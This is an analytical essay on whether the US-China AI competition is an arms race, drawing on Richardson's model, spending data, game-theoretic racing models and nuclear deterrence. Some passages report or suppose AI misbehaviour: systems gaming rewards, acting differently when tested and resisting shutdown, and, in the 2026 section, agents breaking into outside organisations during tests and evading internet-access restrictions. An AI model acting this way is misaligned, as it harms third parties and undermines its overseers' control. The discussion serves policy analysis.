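Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou quote one of the earliest definitions of an arms race, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington: "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" that results from conflicting aims and mutual fears. Later researchers wanted a test they could apply to hundreds of pairs of states, so they used military budgets. Paul Diehl, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), looked for disputes in which both states had raised their military spending by 8 per cent or more a year over the previous three years, a total rise of at least 26 per cent.

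Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, used a similar threshold but applied it only to states that already saw each other as rivals. Their study covers 1816 to 1993, and peacesciencer's guide to their data, *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, gives a total of 71 arms races.

This kind of threshold can't show why a state is arming. From 2002 to 2004 the American and Chinese military budgets both grew by more than 8 per cent a year, but the United States was paying for wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Nioutsikos and colleagues would call this a mutual military build-up. They reserve "arms race" for build-ups that researchers know to be aimed at the rival, which they think only historical work on governments' motives can establish.

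### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, worked out between the world wars what should happen when two states react to each other. In his model a state adds arms in response to its rival's arms and to its own grievances, and cuts back because arms are expensive. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' arms, then each year

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

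Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure how much the cost restrains each side, and *g* and *h* are the grievances.

Suppose both sides have a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 0.8 and a grievance of 10. If *x* is each side's level of arms, they stop adding arms when 0.5*x* − 0.8*x* + 10 = 0, which gives about 33 each. If the reaction rises to 0.9, no such level exists and the build-up never stops.

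| Year | Arms on each side, reaction 0.5 | Arms on each side, reaction 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17 | 21 |
| 5 | 29 | 77 |
| 10 | 33 | 185 |
| 20 | 33 | 640 |

The build-up has no ceiling when the product of the reactions, *k* × *l*, exceeds the product of the restraints, *a* × *b*. When both reactions are 0.9, their product is 0.81, which exceeds the restraints' product of 0.64. One nervous state therefore cannot cause a runaway race if its rival stays fairly calm. If one side has a reaction of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the product is only 0.45, and they settle at about 89 and 68. Both still end up with far more arms than the 33 each would have had if both reactions were 0.5.

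Richardson's equations fitted the combined budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914 very well, though he had only a few years of figures. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he didn't believe states had to behave this way. Real governments run out of money, change leaders and sign treaties, and the model includes none of this.

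### What the spending figures show

The United States and China are clearly rivals, since each plans for a possible war with the other over Taiwan, but their total military spending has not grown abnormally fast. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the following annual increases after inflation.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
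| 2023 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 7.0% |

Neither country reached 8 per cent in any of these years. China came close. Its officially announced budget, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 7.1 or 7.2 per cent every year from 2022 to 2025. A difference of less than one percentage point should not decide whether something is an arms race, so the test of reaction matters more here.

There is little sign that China sets its total military budget in response to American spending. When American military spending was about to rise sharply in 2018, the World Peace Foundation's *New SIPRI figures for world military expenditure* predicted that China would carry on at about its previous rate, "apparently unperturbed by the Trump surge". By SIPRI's estimates, China has spent roughly 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces for years, which suggests that the budget grows mainly because the economy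 does.

But steady military spending can hide a race in one kind of weapon. The Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear warheads numbered in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. American spending may also stop being steady. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50% more than for 2026. If Congress agreed, American spending would easily pass Diehl's threshold, but meeting the full test would require growth over more than one year and a similar rise in China.

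Spending on military AI is much harder to compare. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and reportedly more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in 2027. China publishes no equivalent figure. *Harnessed Lightning* (CSET, 2021) estimated from procurement records that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, similar to what the American armed forces spent. That estimate is too old to show how fast Chinese spending is growing.

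There is better evidence that the two countries' armed forces react to each other over AI. When the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that thousands of cheap autonomous systems would help the United States overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese military thinkers followed American AI projects closely and feared falling behind. Kempkey and colleagues go further and describe arms race dynamics in military AI as already observable. But much of their evidence is about technology and experience spreading between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could happen without a race.

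Commercial investment in AI has grown quickly too. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI rose by 62 per cent in the United States between 2023 and 2024, from $67 billion to $109 billion, and by 19 per cent in China, from $7.8 billion to $9.3 billion. These figures understate China's spending because much of it comes from the state. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach between $84 billion and $98 billion that year, with the government providing more than half. Growth on this scale is abnormal, but most of the money pays for data centres and products that companies hope to sell.

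### Scharre's objection

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that people should stop calling the AI competition between the United States and China an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, so adopting it widely is more like electrifying an economy than building battleships. Military budgets were not growing unusually fast, and the Pentagon spent less than 1 per cent of its budget on AI.

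Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. He described it as a security dilemma, which can arise even if budgets don't grow. Suppose one navy lets software fire its defensive missiles without waiting for an officer, because it wants to react faster. Its rival has to do the same or accept being slower. If it does the same, neither navy gains an advantage, and both have less time in a crisis to find out whether an attack is real. They might also put systems into service before testing them properly.

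*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree with Scharre about AI as a whole, and also tend to agree that a race in AI could include an arms race in its military uses.

The figures for 2026 support Scharre on the first point but weaken his case on spending. The $13.4 billion for autonomous systems was a little over 1 per cent of the American military budget, and $50 billion would be more than 3 per cent of a budget of $1.5 trillion. Much of that would buy airframes, motors and explosives, so it overstates the spending on AI itself, but a fourfold rise in a year is hardly routine modernisation. American spending on AI weapons, at least, may now meet the test of abnormal growth.

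His distinction between a general-purpose technology and a weapon also doesn't always hold. Railways carried grain and passengers, but in 1913 France agreed to lend Russia money for them on condition that it build lines to carry troops towards Germany. German generals counted those lines as part of the Russian threat and worried about how quickly Russia would be able to mobilise by 1917. A civilian technology becomes part of an arms race when governments build it to fit a war plan. Most AI data centres don't fit that description, because companies choose their size and location to serve paying customers. A data centre that a government built mainly to get a decisive military lead would be closer to the Russian railways.

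### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

American officials often speak as if the United States and China were both trying to win an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 the US-China commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

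China's main policy documents are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of its numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, though it also called for civilian and military researchers to share their work. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set the 70 per cent target for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and aims for 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. Neither document sets a date for AGI or superintelligence.

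China has shown some signs of a larger ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Chinese companies have been more direct. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Western companies had used the same language for years without being part of a government programme, so these companies' statements are weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

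China's chip policy is hard to reconcile with a race to reach superintelligence first. Its government has discouraged companies from buying the H200 chips that the United States is willing to sell. If it thought that reaching superintelligence first would decide the future balance of power, it would want as much computing power as it could get. It may be preparing for a long competition in which having its own chips matters more than a year or two of faster progress.

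Chinese companies also keep publishing their models, which helps everyone else catch up. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Rendall and colleagues similarly observe that AI still lacks the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They judge that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

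Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about where the story comes from, so it could be right even if China had a secret superintelligence programme. A programme large enough to matter would be hard to hide completely because it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, but outsiders already have trouble counting China's chips.

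The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports that the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, while in August the head of the AI company Hugging Face said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese models led within a year or so. The quality of Chinese models also doesn't show what the government is aiming for, because good models are useful for factories and hospitals as well as for a race to superintelligence. The public evidence suggests that China's government mainly wants wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers, and that some Chinese companies want more than that. There is little public evidence about what the government would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

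### Who gains from talk of a race

Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which people who knew more than the public, and stood to gain from competition, exaggerated a foreign threat.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material and to override state laws on AI. It warned that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. Nvidia says that the United States will win by selling chips to China, while Anthropic says that it will win by withholding them. Companies usually favor the approach that suits their business, though Anthropic also cites safety.

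Talk of a race can also be sincere or correct. In the 1930s, some of Winston Churchill's figures for the German air force were too high, but Germany was preparing for war. And AI companies do not always argue for going faster. According to The Straits Times, AI executives have called for regulation, and Trump dismissed those calls as a "hoax" in September.

Government agencies can also gain. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds that could reach America. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. By then the United States had begun a huge missile programme, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union rushed to catch up and had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States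 by about 1970. The false alarm was one cause of the Soviet build-up. Another was the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which also convinced Moscow that it needed more missiles.

In Richardson's model, talk of this kind would increase both the grievance and the reaction. Rendall and colleagues fear that it could push China into a race it has not yet joined. There is little direct evidence that American speeches have had this effect so far. China has reacted most clearly to American actions, especially the export controls. But words could matter more once a government is unsure whether a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, because it would then have to decide whether to believe them.

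### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace found that nearly all the disputes between great powers that came with an arms race ended in war, while nearly all the others did not. Critics objected that he had counted each pair of states in the world wars separately, so that two wars supplied most of his cases. Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and found that the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared several ways of measuring arms races and concluded that the connection between arms races and war was real but much weaker than Wallace had thought. The table includes one of her comparisons, which uses Diehl's measure.

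| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

These studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that had deterred both sides from a dispute. Gibler and colleagues therefore identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They found that rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. Arming should have led to fewer disputes if it worked as a deterrent.

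It is still difficult to tell whether arms races cause wars, because states that expect a war have reason to arm for it, and a bitter quarrel can cause both. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, found that races are most likely when states are competing over something important to them, which is also when they are most likely to fight.

Comparing war rates between states that race and states that don't can be misleading. Suppose 100 pairs of states have a bitter quarrel and 900 have a mild one, and that 25 per cent of the bitter quarrels and 5 per cent of the mild ones end in war, whether or not the states race. If 40 pairs in each group race, the racers have 10 + 2 = 12 wars among 80 pairs, or 15 per cent. The others have 15 + 43 = 58 wars among 920 pairs, or about 6 per cent. Racing seems to more than double the risk of war, although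 it has no effect in this example.

Gibler and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only rivals and by modelling disputes and wars as separate steps. That helps, but a list of rivals does not show that some rivalries are far more bitter than others.

Arms races can also create a new reason for war. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but these would arrive later than the Ottoman ships. Nioutsikos and colleagues describe how the Greek prime minister and a leading staff officer began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships arrived. The First World War broke out first, and Britain seized the ships for its own fleet. By some standard measures, Greece and the Ottoman Empire were not in a mutual build-up in any period, so statistical studies can miss the most dangerous races as well as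 exaggerate the danger of others.

Sample's later findings may be the most relevant to the United States and China. She found that, among major powers, military build-ups were associated with war only before 1945. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran an enormous arms race without fighting each other directly. But major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that a statistical analysis could hardly detect a connection even if one existed.

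Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argued that the test of an arms race is whether a state's situation required it, not whether it causes war. A state facing an aggressor that only strength will stop should arm, even if arming might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. It should avoid races that its situation does not require, because they make it less safe and war more likely.

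Whether a state needs to arm depends on more than its rival's wealth. In his university's magazine, GW Research (2012), Glaser pointed out that distance, especially across water, makes a country harder to attack, and that nuclear weapons can deter even a much richer and more powerful enemy. The United States has a large nuclear arsenal and is separated from China by the Pacific Ocean, so it does not need to match every Chinese military advance to protect its own territory. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so the case for an American build-up is strongest for weapons that would help defend it.

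Even over Taiwan, the right choice for the United States depends on what China wants. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) sets out the standard advice that a state should deter a greedy rival by strengthening its forces, and warns that an insecure rival requires more care because arming may frighten it. China's government says it would be recovering its own territory, while most people in Taiwan would see an invasion as conquest. An American build-up could deter that invasion, or it could convince Beijing that it was running out of time to take the island.

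## Does racing make a state safer?

Glaser advises states to avoid arms races that their situation does not require. Whether a state's situation requires an AI race depends on what the winner would gain and how likely the other side is to hold back.

Suppose the United States and China can each race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves, for instance by not training a much stronger model until they can control the last one. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one government, and the same table applies to the other.

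| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

If the other side holds back, a government gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the other side races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each government therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

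If a government thinks the winner has a 40 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds, and considers that outcome as bad as being beaten, then racing alone is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the other side will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 50 per cent. This is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them runs off after a hare.

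With these payoffs, a government should restrain itself only if its confidence that its rival will do the same is greater than 20 per cent divided by the risk of losing control. It needs to be more than 80 per cent sure if the risk is 25 per cent, but only more than 25 per cent sure if the risk is 80 per cent. Below a risk of 20 per cent, no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

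### Trading safety for speed

In practice, governments and companies also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI is a disaster in which every team gets 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 values a rival's safe victory at 0, the same as a disaster.

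Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. The other can win only by taking at least 0.2 less care than the leader. If its enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to it, so it will undercut the leader as long as it can still reduce its care. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its care to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its care level at 0.4. The laggard would have to drop its care to 0.2 to win, and winning with that little care is worth 0.2 to it. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the laggard has no reason to cut corners. In general, the winner's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

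More rivals make the race more dangerous because the best team is likely to have a smaller lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

*Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that knowing the teams' skill can also raise the risk. Two fully hostile teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own, would each choose a care level of 0.5. If they know each other's skill, the winner's care level averages only a third. This is because a small cut in care only slightly improves a team's odds when it knows nothing about skill, but can decide the race when both teams know the gap between them.

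This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In later models of races between states, a lead can improve the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Openness about capabilities is usually safer than secrecy in these models, because some states discover they are too far apart for cutting corners to help. But when even a tiny lead is likely to decide the race, openness is more dangerous, because states that find they are nearly level drastically reduce safety. So people who think a few months' lead in AI would be decisive have the most reason to worry about two rivals finding out they are close.

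Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, looked at when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The paper contrasts this with a race between bitter enemies.

An example with invented numbers explains the contrast. Suppose a state that is behind could deploy an unsafe system now, with a 40 per cent chance of a victory worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, so the state waits if being beaten by a moderate rival is worth 3, but gambles if being beaten by a bitter enemy is worth 1. A weak state with only a 10 per cent chance of winning would wait in both cases, because its gamble is worth 0.5.

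In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the main danger comes from a leader whose lead is too small, so a longer American lead would make everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues focus instead on the state that is behind, which may take a risk even when the leader doesn't have to.

All these models simplify racing. They leave out stealing a rival's work and bombing its data centres, and they represent each government as a single decision-maker that knows how dangerous its technology is. They also assume that taking more care always slows development. Some safety work makes AI systems more reliable and so easier to sell, which would weaken the reason to skimp on it.

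### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever leads a decisive military advantage, and he thinks China will make an all-out effort once its leaders realise this. He takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but sees it as a reason for the United States to get far ahead.

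He argues that a country with a long lead can give up part of it to be careful. At a critical moment, it might delay for six months to become more confident that its AI is safe, or move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still eighteen months ahead, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the winner takes more care when its lead is larger.

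Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty between equals would be unstable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of weapons, so neither would gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could win by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

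The plan requires a long lead that lasts. If the lead is about eight months, as the US Commerce Department's estimate for DeepSeek suggests, six months of caution would leave only two months, which Aschenbrenner considers too short to allow for any safety.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that leads in AI do not last. He notes that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Published research, cheaper training and researchers who change jobs help others to catch up. But a small difference in test scores can take months to close, and American models have stayed ahead. The evidence suggests that a state can stay several months ahead for years if it keeps developing AI, but that this lead would not help it much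 if it wanted to stop.

Abiri mainly argues against the belief that governments should remove safety rules to win the race and then, in his words, "tidy up later". He says this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and winning adds more security than rushing takes away.

He is less convincing about the second condition. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. A rule requiring months of testing before each release would surely delay a company. His better point is that a government would accept a permanent danger for a temporary gain.

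Some supporters of racing reply that researchers can learn to control the most advanced systems only by building them. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, but don't understand why the models do this. He adds that careful rules need not stop research. In 1975, biologists who had paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that grew stricter with the danger of the experiment. The field then flourished. Asilomar shows that caution can be compatible with progress, but it provides little evidence about caution in a race, because the biologists were not trying to gain a military advantage over a rival.

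### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments know it. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous under those conditions.

They first consider how China would react. If China believed that the United States was about to gain power over it, it might attack first. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing the United States. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project with enormous data centres is unlikely to stay hidden. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

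This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, whose plan needs China to be both clearly losing and willing to wait for an offer. He acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous" at first. He hopes that a generous deal will persuade China not to attack, but China would have to trust a country that would soon be able to break its promises without consequences.

The second danger is loss of control. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. A system may also behave well in training for reasons its developers don't understand, and then behave differently in use. Some systems can already tell when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. It might pursue a goal that used up resources people need, and it would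 resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching its goal.

Nobody knows how likely developers are to lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though an AI that seeks power may not get it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the risk, but they argue that it must be higher if the case for racing is right, because AI can give one country a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to respond. Its own developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it.

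The third danger is that a few officials or executives in the winning state might be able to take over their own country, because they would control a system stronger than any army. Coup plotters ordinarily need soldiers who will obey them, but an AI might obey every order. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win partly to protect democracy, and relies on the US Constitution to restrain the winners. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project run quickly and in secret could be accountable to voters.

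Rendall and colleagues' list of dangers overlaps with theirs, but begins with the possibility that the United States would lose a race it had provoked. They also point out that governments and companies will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everyone. Suppose ten teams have each built an unsafe system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team releases its system is 65 per cent.

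Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. In their example, where mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing, a government would need to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

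That conclusion depends on how bad it is to be beaten. If superintelligence is decisive, a race is more dangerous, but so is trusting a rival, because a government that holds back while its rival races could lose everything. If the value of being beaten in the second table above changes from 0 to −20 and the other numbers stay the same, restraint is worth 24*p* − 20 and racing is still worth 1 + 2*p*. A government should then hold back only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will too.

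Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead and build superintelligence. The United States is on the verge of building it and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint is therefore strongest well before that point, when neither side is close and each would have time to react if the other cheated.

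Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control largely agree about how fast AI will improve. They disagree about whether anyone could control the result. In the payoff tables, the risk of losing control reduced the 5 to a 3. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without transforming the balance of power. If that group is right, a state would gain little by racing to superintelligence and would do better to spread good AI through its economy.

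### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It thus made its caution depend on the size of its lead, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

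The events of the summer fit the model less well. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused part of its training of new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

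In September OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause training and other work with tools for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

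These companies slowed down even though they had close competitors, so competition does not always override caution. But they did so after their own systems had caused trouble, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Much of the harm from a break-in also falls on the company, whereas the disaster in the models falls on everyone. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that had not yet appeared.

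The first pause also lost little ground to China, since two weeks is about 6 per cent of an eight-month lead. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, because customers can switch to a competitor the same day. It is also the best evidence from 2026 that a leading company will give up ground for safety.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both could be speaking as players in a stag hunt, who would hold back if others did, or as players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would call for mutual restraint because it gives each player 4 instead of 1, and then race anyway. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting evaluators, which need not slow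 it down much, so its conduct does not show which game it thinks it is playing.

President Trump rejected the calls to slow down. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Rendall and colleagues quote his promise that it would continue to lead China. His refusal is consistent with both tables. He may think that the risk of losing control is small, or that China would race whatever the United States did. Nobody has been able to measure that risk, and the public evidence gives little support to the belief that China would race regardless.

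### From companies to states

A government can order all the competing companies in its country to stop at the same time, which would remove most of the pressure on each of them. No authority can order the United States and China to stop. A government may also fear conquest, which is worse than a company's loss of customers. For both reasons, caution among companies is a poor guide to how states would behave in a crisis.

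In other ways, states have more room than companies to be careful. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, while the United States is months ahead of China. Fewer states than companies can compete at the frontier, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer rivals lowers the risk. Companies also own most American chips, so they can slow the country down by pausing, whether or not the president wants it.

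The Manhattan Project is a useful guide to how a state behaves when it believes it is racing for a decisive weapon. American and British scientists began it largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Despite their fear of Germany, the scientists did the calculations and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

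But Germany had given up any serious attempt to build an atomic bomb by the end of 1942, and the Allies learned this only in late 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose was gone. The others continued, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then it was planning to use the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to building one.

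## Could a lead in AI overturn the balance of power, and would a rival attack to prevent it?

For four years after that first test, the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, but it did not come to rule the world. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949.

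Some writers expect a monopoly on superintelligence to matter far more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. An actor with such a lead could also keep its dominant position. A government that thought a rival was about to gain that advantage would have a reason to attack while it still could.

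### Advantage with and without nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. At the lower level, AI makes a state dominant in everything short of nuclear war, but its rivals can still destroy its cities. At the higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, the state can also eliminate its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

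The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) that the lower level would change less than people expect. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of America's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a war with a great power. Its nuclear weapons now make North Korea very dangerous to invade, however large the attacker's economy.

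Fearon compares the old kind of war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

A lead in AI could still help a state take territory from a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons, or take something that a nuclear rival values little. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to retake much of Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting against American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that on the whole AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

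### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The table lists the main routes that he and others propose, with countermeasures drawn mostly from Fearon's chapter.

| Route | What AI might add | What the other side could do |
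|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy the launchers | Combine data from many sensors to track submarines and missile trucks | Build decoys, move launchers at random, keep bombers in the air |
| Shoot down the missiles that survive | Better tracking, and robot factories that make interceptors in huge numbers | Use decoys and missiles that change course, or weapons that do not fly, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo |
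| Disable the command system | Break into the computers that carry orders | Disconnect them from outside networks and keep random code tables on paper |

Suppose a state has 60 missile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. On average three launchers survive, and each could destroy a city. The attacker would need a 98.9 per cent chance against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all.

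But the attempts may not be independent. If all the launchers hide in the same way, one discovery could expose them all. In the extreme case, the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 60 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance of complete success rises from 5 to 95 per cent. This is a good reason to divide weapons among submarines, trucks, bombers and silos, because a method that finds submarines will not find trucks.

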